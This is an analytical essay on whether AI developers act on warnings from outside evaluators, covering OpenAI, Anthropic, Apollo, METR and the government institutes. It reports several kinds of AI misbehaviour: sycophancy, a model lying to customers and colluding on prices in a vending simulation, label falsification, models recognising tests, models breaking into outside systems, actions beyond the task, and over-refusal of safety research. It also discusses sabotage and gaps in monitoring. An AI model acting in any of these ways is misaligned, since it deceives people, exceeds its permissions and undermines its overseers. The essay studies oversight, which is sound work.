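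OpenAI rolled out the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. On 2 May it published an account of the episode and called the launch "the wrong call".

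The company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes give higher ratings to answers that agree with them.

According to the account, the testers' concern was easy to override because the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination and deception, but mainly to track its overall progress. The process had no rule for what to do when an experienced tester disliked a model's manner.

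OpenAI promised to formally treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative concerns even when A/B tests looked good. It would also add sycophancy tests to its launch process and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It would start announcing what had changed in each update, even small ones, and explaining the known limitations.

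Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That is easy to see in hindsight. If testers find something slightly off before every launch, a company that always held back in response would never release anything, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers raise such doubts. The testers also had not identified the fault behind the problem. Still, their doubts were a reason to investigate further before sending the update to everyone, and a few more days of testing would have been only a short delay. An OpenAI employee had boasted on X that the company had never shipped an update to its main 4o line so quickly, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

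OpenAI's account is unusually frank about the decision, but it leaves out how many testers had doubts, what exactly they wrote, and who decided to go ahead. Outsiders can check a new model's release notes to see whether OpenAI has listed the model's limitations. But if OpenAI kept its main promise and blocked a launch because a tester was uneasy, the public would probably never hear of it. They would be just as unlikely to learn that OpenAI had broken the promise, unless the model misbehaved in public again.

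### Safeguard tests by the UK and US institutes

The government institutes' work with Anthropic in 2025 shows that a developer can act on warnings when evaluators are involved early. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with consultations and grew over a year into continuing access at various stages of model development. The testers received early safeguards, non-public configurations and internal security information, and looked for ways around the protections. Their findings informed changes to Anthropic's defences, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

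OpenAI gave similar access. The UK AI Security Institute credits both companies with providing non-public tools and details of their safeguards, but it leaves the companies to describe the vulnerabilities and repairs in their own posts. Readers therefore have the developers' account of what the institutes found and how well the fixes worked. The institute's praise is good evidence that the collaboration was useful, but it does not confirm that any particular repair worked.

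The institute could publish how many serious weaknesses it reported, how many the developer says it has fixed, and how many of those fixes the institute has tested, without revealing the technical details.

Early access is more useful than a verdict delivered shortly before launch because the developer is still building the safeguards and can change them without missing a release date or admitting to a public failure. As eWeek points out, the UK institute lost this opportunity when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from it in September 2026. A later review can still find problems, but by then customers are using the model.

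Even when the institutes test a model before release, the public may learn very little. Both did so with Opus 4, checking for risks such as weapons and cyberattacks. *Notes on Claude 4 system card* criticizes the system card for barely mentioning their results, though it presented Apollo's warning at length.

A later case is better documented, although it concerns the model's behaviour rather than its safeguards. In an earlier audit, the UK institute found that Claude models refused to help with some legitimate AI safety research. Anthropic built a test for this kind of refusal, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much better on it than earlier models.

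Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the institute then ran its own tests and found that Opus 4.6 refused safety research tasks in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. The testing took three working days and used an early snapshot, but the institute later confirmed that its conclusions also seemed to hold for the final model. This is close to a verified change because the same evaluator found the problem, measured it again after the developer had worked on it, and checked that the result applied to the released model.

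The institute also reported that Opus 4.6 still refused the same tasks more often when their stated purpose was safety research, and that it often completed the work while expressing disapproval. Whether the audit caused the improvement is less certain, since much else changes between one model and the next.

### Cases from 2026

In the best-documented outside warnings of 2026, evaluators raised concerns but did not object to release. Anthropic gave Apollo an early version of Opus 4.6 on 24 January and another two days later. Apollo saw no egregious misalignment in its preliminary tests. But the model wrote very often that it might be in a test, so Apollo did not think its good behaviour was worth much as evidence. Apollo declined to give a formal assessment because better experiments would have taken a long time to develop. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, twelve days after Apollo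 first got access.

In a summary that Apollo helped write, Anthropic told readers not to count the testing as evidence for or against the model. In *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critic complained that Anthropic had treated this as a procedural footnote when it should have been a cause for alarm. Both organisations were right to publish the summary, because a polite but empty assessment would have been worse. But the critic has a point. An evaluator that cannot block a release also can't make the developer wait for better evidence, so an inconclusive test may delay the release no more than a favourable one would.

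Another evaluator, Andon Labs, found a problem it had not set out to test for. It had Opus 4.6 run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and told the model in the prompt that only its final bank balance would count. Opus 4.6 made more money than any previous model, but it also colluded on prices and lied to suppliers about exclusivity and to customers about refunds. After promising one customer a refund, it reasoned that it could skip the payment because every dollar mattered.

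Anthropic published the findings and advised companies that build on the model to be more careful than before with prompts that set a single narrow target. This response is documented, but it leaves customers to avoid the behaviour. Many of them will never read a system card, and it is not unusual to tell an AI agent to maximise profit.

Apollo Research was more willing to assess OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra but had a similar doubt about the results. Its *A Science of Scheming* reports that Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra mentioned the possibility of a test in 41–51% of samples, so it may have behaved differently than it would outside tests. Apollo also had only three days for the assessment. It concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

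Apollo's list of its pre-release assessments has eight entries for 2026, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Apollo does not report advising against release in any of them. The most recent Claude model on the list is Opus 4.6, and Apollo does not say there why later ones are absent.

### Which cases become public

These cases are a poor sample of what happens after a warning. The public knows about Apollo's advice on Opus 4 because Anthropic chose to publish it. Fortune (2025) noted that Google and OpenAI had recently drawn criticism for publishing model cards late or not at all. If an evaluator had objected to one of those models, the objection could easily have stayed in a private report. Apollo's list might not have revealed it either, since its entry for Opus 4 describes the deception but omits the advice against deployment.

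OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent about GPT-4o, because hundreds of millions of people had access to it and the company had to explain why it was withdrawing the update. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be fairly subtle. If the fault had in fact been subtle, the testers would have been just as uneasy, but OpenAI would have had no reason to mention their concerns.

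The institutes' work on safeguards became public because everyone involved could be proud of it. A similar collaboration in which the developer rejected half of the findings would be less appealing to publicize.

The missing cases probably include some bad ones, such as warnings that a developer ignored about harms that nobody traced to the model. They must also include some good ones, because a developer that quietly repairs a fault, or abandons a model because of what an evaluator found, may publish nothing about it. So nobody can work out from the public cases how often developers act on warnings, or whether the typical response is better or worse than Anthropic's.

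Ranking companies by their known warnings would also be unfair. Anthropic's disclosure led to headlines about a deceptive model, which a company that kept the same advice private would have avoided. A fairer count must include every warning, recorded before anyone knew how the release would turn out. Evaluators could start such a count by publishing, for each model, how many recommendations they made and how many the developer answered.

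## Do developers publish their answers to recommendations?

The public record comes close to a proper count of recommendations and answers for one model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. It was released in August 2025 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and train further. Three outside reviewers had sent OpenAI recommendations before the release. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the number OpenAI acted on and describes many of them. METR, one of the reviewers, published its own account, so readers can compare the two.

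### What the reviewers could recommend

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot add safeguards or withdraw it, and an attacker can train it to stop refusing harmful requests. OpenAI therefore trained versions of gpt-oss-120b as an attacker might, to comply with unsafe prompts and to perform as well as possible on biology or hacking tasks. It wanted to know whether these versions would reach "High" capability, the level at which its safety framework treats a model as posing new risks of severe harm.

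OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the major AI companies could repeat such training. The company instead asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them a draft of its paper, details of the training data and results from a similar experiment on an older model, o4-mini. The reviewers also had a one-hour question session with the paper's authors.

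OpenAI set criteria in advance for the recommendations it wanted. According to METR, a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either add an evaluation or improve elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full capabilities. OpenAI also had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days, with data it could obtain. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model.

The deadline made it hard for OpenAI to dismiss a recommendation that met these conditions as impractical. But it also ruled out advice that would have mattered a great deal if the experiments had a deep flaw. For example, a reviewer who thought OpenAI needed a three-month laboratory study with human volunteers could not have recommended one within the guidelines. The share of recommendations that OpenAI accepted therefore doesn't account for the most demanding requests, which the guidelines had already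 excluded.

The review also relied on OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker. METR noted that OpenAI had not asked it to consider attackers with more resources than the company assumed. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively and then publish its version for others to build on.

### Two counts of the same advice

OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from the three reviewers and reported acting on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent. After reading the published research paper, it judged that OpenAI had implemented 8.

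| Type of recommendation | Made by METR | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
| Additional evaluations | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Mitigations | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

METR also wrote that OpenAI said in its model card that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. The card has no separate figure for METR, and the only 9 in its tally is the number of urgent recommendations from all reviewers. METR may have taken its figure from OpenAI's private reply or misread the card. If OpenAI did count 9 as incorporated, the one that METR didn't count is probably an urgent recommendation that it considered only partly addressed.

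Some of the other numbers are inconsistent. If METR made 17 of the 22 recommendations, SecureBio and Kang made the other 5, but 6 of the 12 urgent ones must have come from them. OpenAI's figures also imply that it acted on only 2 non-urgent recommendations, but METR counts 3 among its own recommendations alone. Perhaps METR changed some urgency labels after it submitted the list, or OpenAI merged some items and split others. Nothing suggests that either organisation was hiding anything. A shared numbered list would have prevented the confusion and let readers follow each recommendation from the reviewer to OpenAI's decision.

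The card's appendix describes 13 items from all the reviewers together, 10 adopted and 3 rejected, which is fewer than METR alone submitted. Grouping probably explains part of the gap, since one entry covers both the criteria for High capability and the use of a particular biology test. But by OpenAI's own figures, it did not act on 11 recommendations. The card explains why for the 3 urgent ones, and OpenAI has published no explanation for the other 8.

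In its November 2025 post, OpenAI wrote of the recommendations it received that it had "provided rationales for those we did not adopt". METR confirms that OpenAI gave the reviewers reasons, so the statement fairly describes the private reply, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the card contains all the reasons.

The figures still give some idea of OpenAI's priorities. It acted on three quarters of the urgent recommendations and a fifth of the rest, which looks like sensible triage before a release. By METR's count, it followed most of the advice on elicitation but carried out only two of the six additional evaluations. It may have left out the other four only because new evaluations take time to build, but OpenAI has not published a reason.

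A tally also gives equal weight to very different changes. Some of the adopted items clarified details in the research paper, such as how OpenAI had calculated human experts' scores, while others changed the evidence. METR had paid particular attention to ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can say how to fix a serious error in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI's earlier model o3 was close to the High level and had beaten the expert baseline in all four biology evaluations except ProtocolQA, so the result of that test could plausibly determine whether a model counted as High.

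METR asked for more checks on this test, and OpenAI responded substantially, though it was free to ignore the advice. An earlier version of the test had overestimated how well models performed, so OpenAI corrected it and ran all the models again. OpenAI also added training data on faulty procedures and built a similar test from 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The material was not available online, so a model could not have learned the answers there.

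A recommendation counted as implemented may have been only partly carried out. METR had asked for plots showing how performance on the biology and hacking evaluations rises when the model gets more computing power to work on its answers. OpenAI listed the item as done for both subjects. METR found the plots for only one evaluation but still counted the item as implemented, so METR's tally may be slightly too high.

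METR based its judgement on the published paper and did not rerun the experiments, so it could confirm that OpenAI had reported the changes, but not that the new training had drawn out everything the model could do.

### What OpenAI rejected, and why

METR thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all six of METR's urgent recommendations, so the three urgent recommendations rejected in OpenAI's appendix presumably came from the other reviewers.

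One reviewer wanted OpenAI to apply "best-of-N", in which the model makes several attempts and a program selects the best, to every evaluation. A patient attacker could do the same, so testing a single attempt may understate the danger. OpenAI replied that it had already run some experiments of this kind and expected little further gain from applying the method to every evaluation. That is plausible, and the list of adopted items includes a similar method for the hacking evaluations. Outsiders would need the results of those experiments to judge whether the gain would be small.

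Another recommendation was to remove ProtocolQA from the criteria for High capability because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that the test measured something its other tests did not, so dropping it would leave a major gap, and that broader changes to the criteria were out of scope for this release. METR was asking OpenAI to make the same test more robust, so OpenAI could not have fully followed both recommendations. Some rejections are therefore normal when a developer asks several experts.

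This rejection also happened to suit OpenAI. Every model it tested scored below the experts on ProtocolQA, so keeping the test preserved a reason to place gpt-oss-120b below High. The decision may well have been scientifically right, but it illustrates why developers should publish their reasons for rejecting a recommendation, especially when the rejection makes a release easier to justify.

In the remaining proposal, a reviewer suggested counting refusals by closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, as failures. This would help show how far an open model could fill the gaps those refusals leave. OpenAI replied that all but one of the closed models already answered the harmless tasks it used as stand-ins for dangerous ones, so the comparison would show little about malicious requests.

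Each of these answers is a sentence or two long, but readers can learn from it what the reviewer wanted and why OpenAI declined. Eight more answers of this length would have added about a page.

OpenAI also answered a finding that came without a recommendation. SecureBio, which tested the model as well as reviewing the method, found that a version OpenAI had adversarially trained generally did better on biology tasks than an ordinary version of DeepSeek's R1, though worse than o3. R1 was the strongest open model available when SecureBio began, so the release might have given attackers something new. OpenAI ran further comparisons and reported that two newer open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, had since become competitive with gpt-oss-120b. This addressed the concern directly, but OpenAI ran the follow-up tests itself.

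### The thresholds that OpenAI kept private

The two accounts disagree most sharply about whether OpenAI clarified what "High" means. METR had urgently requested clear criteria and a justification for them. OpenAI listed this among the recommendations it had adopted and wrote that it had clarified the criteria. METR disagreed, finding that OpenAI still had not published, for instance, which expert baselines a model would need to exceed.

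OpenAI told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after seeing the published paper, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR therefore classed the recommendation as partly addressed.

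There is a case for using judgement here, because no single score can show whether a model would help somebody make a weapon. But the point of fixing a threshold in advance is to stop people from moving it after seeing the results. If only OpenAI knows the threshold, outsiders cannot tell whether it moved. As a compromise, METR suggested that a developer could update its thresholds regularly, as long as it showed them to the public or to outside reviewers before using them in an evaluation.

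This was the urgent METR recommendation most closely connected to the release. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after the adversarial training. METR had helped improve the evidence for that conclusion, but did not say in its post whether the conclusion was right. Without the thresholds, readers cannot tell which test results would have changed the group's conclusion.

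METR's post also omits a piece of evidence that METR had wanted to include. During publication review, OpenAI asked METR to remove a reference in its discussion of the thresholds to differences between an early draft of the research paper and the published version. OpenAI regards the content of its drafts as confidential, which is a common and reasonable policy. METR removed the reference and disclosed the removal in a footnote, adding that its conclusions had not changed.

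A comparison of the two versions would have been the most direct public evidence of what OpenAI changed in response to the advice. OpenAI could have kept the rest of the draft confidential and still let METR describe how the passage on thresholds had changed.

### How common is such a record?

The gpt-oss record exists partly because OpenAI asked for structured recommendations, which are easy to count and answer. OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that it hoped to use this kind of review more widely where outsiders could not practically run the tests themselves.

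The most recent comparison across companies suggests that the practice has not spread far. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) covers nine companies and one leading model from each. One of its indicators is whether a developer commissions independent experts to check its dangerous-capability evaluations and its interpretation of them. The review of gpt-oss-120b largely fits that description, but the Institute found no mention of such a review for any of the nine models.

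That result may be a little harsh, because a company can commission a review that does not concern its latest model, such as METR's review of Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. But a customer looking for such a review of the model on sale would have found none for any of the nine.

The companies do better on a simpler measure, whether outsiders tested the model before release and whether the developer names them.

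| Developer and model | Outside testers named | How results reach the public |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic writes a summary; evaluators may publish after company review |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, SecureBio, Irregular, CAISI and the UK institute | Excerpts or summaries in the system card, where OpenAI has the final say; evaluators may publish separately after company review |
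| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis | Google writes a summary and has the final say |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Eight organisations, including Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio | Meta summarises findings such as Apollo's; evaluators' freedom to publish is unclear |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None | No results from outside testers |
| Z.ai, GLM 5 | None; the company reported commissioning no such tests | No results from outside testers |
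| DeepSeek V4, Alibaba Qwen 3.5 Max and Mistral Large 3 | None | No results from outside testers |

Four of the nine developers name outside testers and publish at least a summary of some results. It is unknown how many of the four explain what they did about those results, because the Institute's indicator does not cover this. The indicator assesses the testers' identity, access, payment and freedom to publish, so a company could get full marks even if it ignored every finding.

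Naming outside testers has become somewhat more common. In an earlier edition, which covered eight companies and models such as GPT-5, the Future of Life Institute found that Google had used outside testers without naming any, and found no mention of outside testing at Meta. Both companies now name their testers. Some others name fewer than they used to: Z.ai had previously named a Chinese government-affiliated academy, and Anthropic had named Apollo Research and the UK institute for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

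Naming more evaluators does not necessarily make reporting better. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that reports of outside assessments vary widely, even between models from the same developer, and that system cards often refer to evaluators only in general terms and include little about their methods. It also cites analyses in which the quality of reporting declined over time. Explaining what an evaluator found and how the company responded takes more effort than naming the evaluator, and may be embarrassing.

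When developers do describe a response, they usually put it beside the finding, as Anthropic did with Apollo's warning about Claude Opus 4, rather than in a list that would also show which findings they had not answered.

A developer may also publish an answer that no outsider has confirmed. OpenAI reported that it had addressed a problem with GPT-5.5, and that in its external red-teaming campaigns the final version had blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks, which are ways of getting past a model's safeguards against hacking. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that the UK institute could not verify how well the final configuration worked, and concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word.

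OpenAI's more recent *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with a feature that could help, a dated log of changes, which had six entries by the end of September. On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI revised the section on alignment to explain that observing no failures does not prove that a model is reliable in every setting. It also removed a plot that it thought could cause confusion. On 22 September, it corrected some health scores after finding that it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

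This is much better than changing a card without telling anyone. But the log doesn't include who prompted each change, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI found the problems itself or was answering an outside critic. OpenAI could add this in a few words whenever the critic agreed.

The same log could record what happens to evaluators' findings. The card includes results from outside testers, such as the UK institute's on supply-chain attacks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, the institute found that Astra sometimes took actions outside its task even when the testers had stated the limits explicitly. If OpenAI later reduced this behaviour, a dated entry could describe the change and link to a retest.

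### A standard place for the answer

Researchers have proposed formats that would make answers easier to find. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) reviewed 68 papers on how developers report evaluations. They found that outside findings may go uninvestigated when nobody knows where to send a concern or how the developer will handle it. They propose "response accountability", under which every evaluation report would include a procedure for challenges.

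Under this proposal, the report would link to a form for disputing its claims and name the team responsible for replying. The developer would publish its criteria for reviewing challenges and its deadlines for a response and a decision, so critics would know when a reply was late. If the developer confirmed a problem, it would have to correct the report or evaluate the model further.

Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in sample cards for three models: OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemini Flash 2.0. They found no third-party risk assessment for any of the models and no structured way to report a flaw. Qwen's developers offered general community contacts, and Google sent users to a developer forum. A forum post can get a helpful reply, but it doesn't require any particular team to make a decision.

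Three models are too few to show what the whole industry does, and two of them are small and pose much less risk than the systems METR or Apollo usually test. The format is also preliminary, and Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to find out whether it is useful in practice and how much work it would create for developers.

Their procedure mainly suits challenges to a report that is already public, but an evaluator's advice before release may never appear in the report. A similarly named proposal, *Evaluation Cards* (2026), would partly address this by having reports disclose whether anyone ran an evaluation on an earlier version without reporting it, what legal or strategic limits applied to publication, and who received the results at each stage. Readers could then see, for example, that an evaluator had delivered its results weeks before a launch, and ask what the developer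 had done in the meantime.

Neither format alone would produce the list of accepted and rejected recommendations that Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish. The sample card in *EvalCards* comes close because its table of third-party assessments already has columns for the evaluator, the risk, the result and a link to the report. Two more columns could hold the evaluator's recommendation and the developer's decision, with a reason. The table for gpt-oss-120b would have had 22 rows.

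## What changed when one evaluator reviewed the same developer repeatedly?

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR reviewed all or part of four risk reports in which Anthropic argues for its own estimate of how likely its models are to help cause a catastrophe. OpenAI answered the gpt-oss reviewers once, about one release, but a series of reviews lets readers check whether an objection from one review comes up again in the next.

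Anthropic could respond to an objection by correcting the document, by changing how it trains, tests or monitors models, or by changing a decision about release. A correction is usually the easiest for the company. It matters because outsiders rely on these documents, but it doesn't change the model.

### October 2025: a wrong answer about training

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety framework might later impose. They examined whether Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which were already in public use, might commit sabotage on their own initiative, for instance by planting flaws in code or poisoning the training data of later models. They concluded that the risk of this contributing to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. A LessWrong post, *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot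 sabotage risk*, welcomed the report as the first time a developer had made something like a safety case, a structured argument that a model is safe enough to use.

METR began its review on 20 August 2025. It saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from the company's alignment tests. It could also ask Apollo Research about the early Opus 4 snapshot that Apollo had advised against deploying.

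The most useful step was a checklist of assurances, like the one METR got from OpenAI for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR asked Anthropic to confirm, among other things, that it had not directly penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its reasoning. A model trained under such a penalty may learn to leave its plans out of its reasoning, which would falsely reassure people who read it.

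Anthropic replied that the training pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. It later published information about the problem in the system card for another model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

The wrong answer seems to have come from a miscommunication inside the company, because the people replying to METR did not know everything their colleagues had done in training. Anthropic's staff had already been surprised in this way once, when they found they had left a dataset out of Opus 4's training. An outsider who asks for details can be useful even without running any tests, because the developer has to check those details.

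METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview when it finished the review, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. These checks could catch an honest mistake, but probably not a developer determined to mislead its reviewer.

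METR's earlier draft listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor issues, some of them new. METR agreed that the risk was low, but it thought Anthropic was too sure that Opus 4 could not hide misaligned goals. The model might act on such goals by something like instinct, without writing them down. It might also recognise a test without reasoning about it.

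METR's recommendations included recording incidents more thoroughly, testing whether models could tell evaluations from real use, and finding better ways to put an upper limit on what models could do. All three subjects came up again in 2026.

### March 2026: two reviews of one report

On 11 February 2026, six days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent METR a draft of its sabotage risk report. METR asked more than two dozen questions and returned a draft review on 25 February. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version.

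METR published both reviews. In a summary, METR (2026) recommended the review of the first version because it covered the report as Anthropic had originally submitted it. Publishing both was a good decision. If METR had published only the second review, readers would have seen a better report and fewer objections, with no way to tell how much of the improvement came from the reviewer.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the objections that the revision resolved: 2 significant, 6 minor and 1 that the two sides had already mostly settled in private. One significant objection concerned where misaligned goals might come from. Anthropic had concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, but METR pointed out that the goals might also come from earlier training on huge amounts of text or from fine-tuning on examples.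 In the other significant objection, METR wanted Anthropic to describe the abilities a model would need to commit sabotage, ideally in testable terms.

METR dropped some further objections because of information that Anthropic did not put in the report. For example, the UK AI Security Institute had measured, after its earlier audit, that Opus 4.6 was more willing to help with AI safety research. METR doubted that this improvement meant much without an explanation of the cause. Anthropic privately gave METR an explanation that satisfied it, but the review does not include that explanation.

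Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. In private answers to METR, it then said that the experiments behind this claim had methodological problems and that the model had probably performed worse than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected faults.

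The larger disagreements remained after the revision. METR still thought that Opus 4.6 might recognise Anthropic's artificial test scenarios. It was also unconvinced by the evidence on the model's limits, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. METR had recommended work on both problems in October. Five months is not long for research this hard, but someone who read only the March review would not know that METR had raised these problems before.

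METR also noticed that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report left out a condition from the 2025 report. The 2025 report's conclusion applied to later models only if certain conditions stayed true. One was that no other major AI developer used a Claude model at scale, since another company might have weaker protections against sabotage. METR asked Anthropic to restore this condition, but the revised report still did not include it. A reviewer new to Anthropic might not have spotted the omission.

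METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It added that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, evidence that would not have been available in a review before release.

### Three weeks inside the company

In the same month, METR tried a different method, which Charnock and colleagues describe as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own AI agents and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. Anthropic closed one serious gap in under 24 hours.

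That repair is the clearest change to practice in the whole sequence. It was quick partly because the monitor failed in front of the engineers who built it, which left the two sides little to argue about. In its written reviews, by contrast, METR often disputes how much weight a piece of evidence deserves, and reasonable people can disagree about that for months.

The pilot was also small. One person working for three weeks could examine only some of the monitoring and had little time for retests. METR describes no procedure for what would happen if Anthropic refused to fix a problem, so it seems to have relied on the company's goodwill. Goodwill was enough for the gap Anthropic closed, which was presumably cheap to fix. A fix that was expensive or slowed down the company's researchers would have been a harder test of it.

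In its written review that month, METR also recommended expanding the monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, from 10% to closer to 100%. It wanted staff to deliberately attack several other internal checks too, including code review.

### May 2026: the missing answer

METR's next review covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic's main evidence was again the survey of 16 employees. They judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

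Five of the 16 participants did not at first choose the most reassuring answer. Three thought the model could probably do this, and two thought it already could. Anthropic contacted all five and then reported that "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined". METR had accepted this in March, when it wrote that all five had changed to negative answers. Its only concern then was that the follow-up might have pressured them.

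For the new review, Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and more detail about the follow-up. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and had counted the missing answer as a "no". METR proposed a more accurate summary, in which fifteen participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

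The mistake affected one answer in 16 and would not have changed the conclusion. But that respondent had first given an answer that implied a higher risk, so the mistake made the survey look unanimous when it was not. METR found the mistake only by revisiting the same survey with better access.

The survey had other weaknesses. The lowest probability employees could choose was "<50%", so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was nearly zero. Anthropic had also told them that the survey was one of its main inputs in deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level. In one table, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR recommended more neutral wording, more participants and an option for chances below 1%. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed the five hard, but it had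 seen only summaries of those conversations.

METR again wrote two reviews. The second left out the complaint about the missing answer, because METR expected Anthropic to correct the report. It also left out a minor complaint that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest" when describing the improvements. METR finished this version before the corrections appeared, so it does not confirm that Anthropic made them. METR (2026) promised a further update if changes in the public report materially affected its opinion.

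METR's overall verdict was harsher than in March. It agreed that the risk was very low, but thought the evidence in the report was inadequate to show it. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone. It agreed because of its own tests, and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating an important field of research.

Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate AI research. METR objected that AI could be dangerous without full automation, a point that became important later. If AI systems wrote the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

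### August and September: a new report and a missed incident

Anthropic published its next risk report in mid-August 2026. The 186-page report covered the company's models as of 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, noted that Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

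In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) explains that Anthropic thought its arguments supported a risk rating of "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. METR had complained of overconfidence since its first review, so it may have had some influence. But the models' increased capability would be enough to explain the change, and so would Anthropic's disclosure two weeks earlier that Claude models had broken into real outside systems during tests.

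Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, its independent oversight body, could request an outside review of the report. It had not done so when the report appeared, and Mowshowitz thought it should next time. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review of the misalignment section by Claude, the company's own AI model. METR's reviews of two sections followed in October and November. A request from the Trust could have given the reviewer someone other than Anthropic's management to report to, which would help if the reviewer and management seriously disagreed.

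Preparing for outside scrutiny had exposed another mistake. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases.

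Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company's staff found a set that an earlier search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other cases as serious.

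In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into a real system. This happened before METR took comfort in March from the lack of major incidents, but apparently nobody at Anthropic knew about it then. METR's statement was still accurate, because it referred to the model's public use. In hindsight, METR's 2025 advice to put more effort into finding and recording incidents looks very good.

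### October 2026: low risk, weak evidence

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's opinion of the August report's central argument. The reviewers called their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

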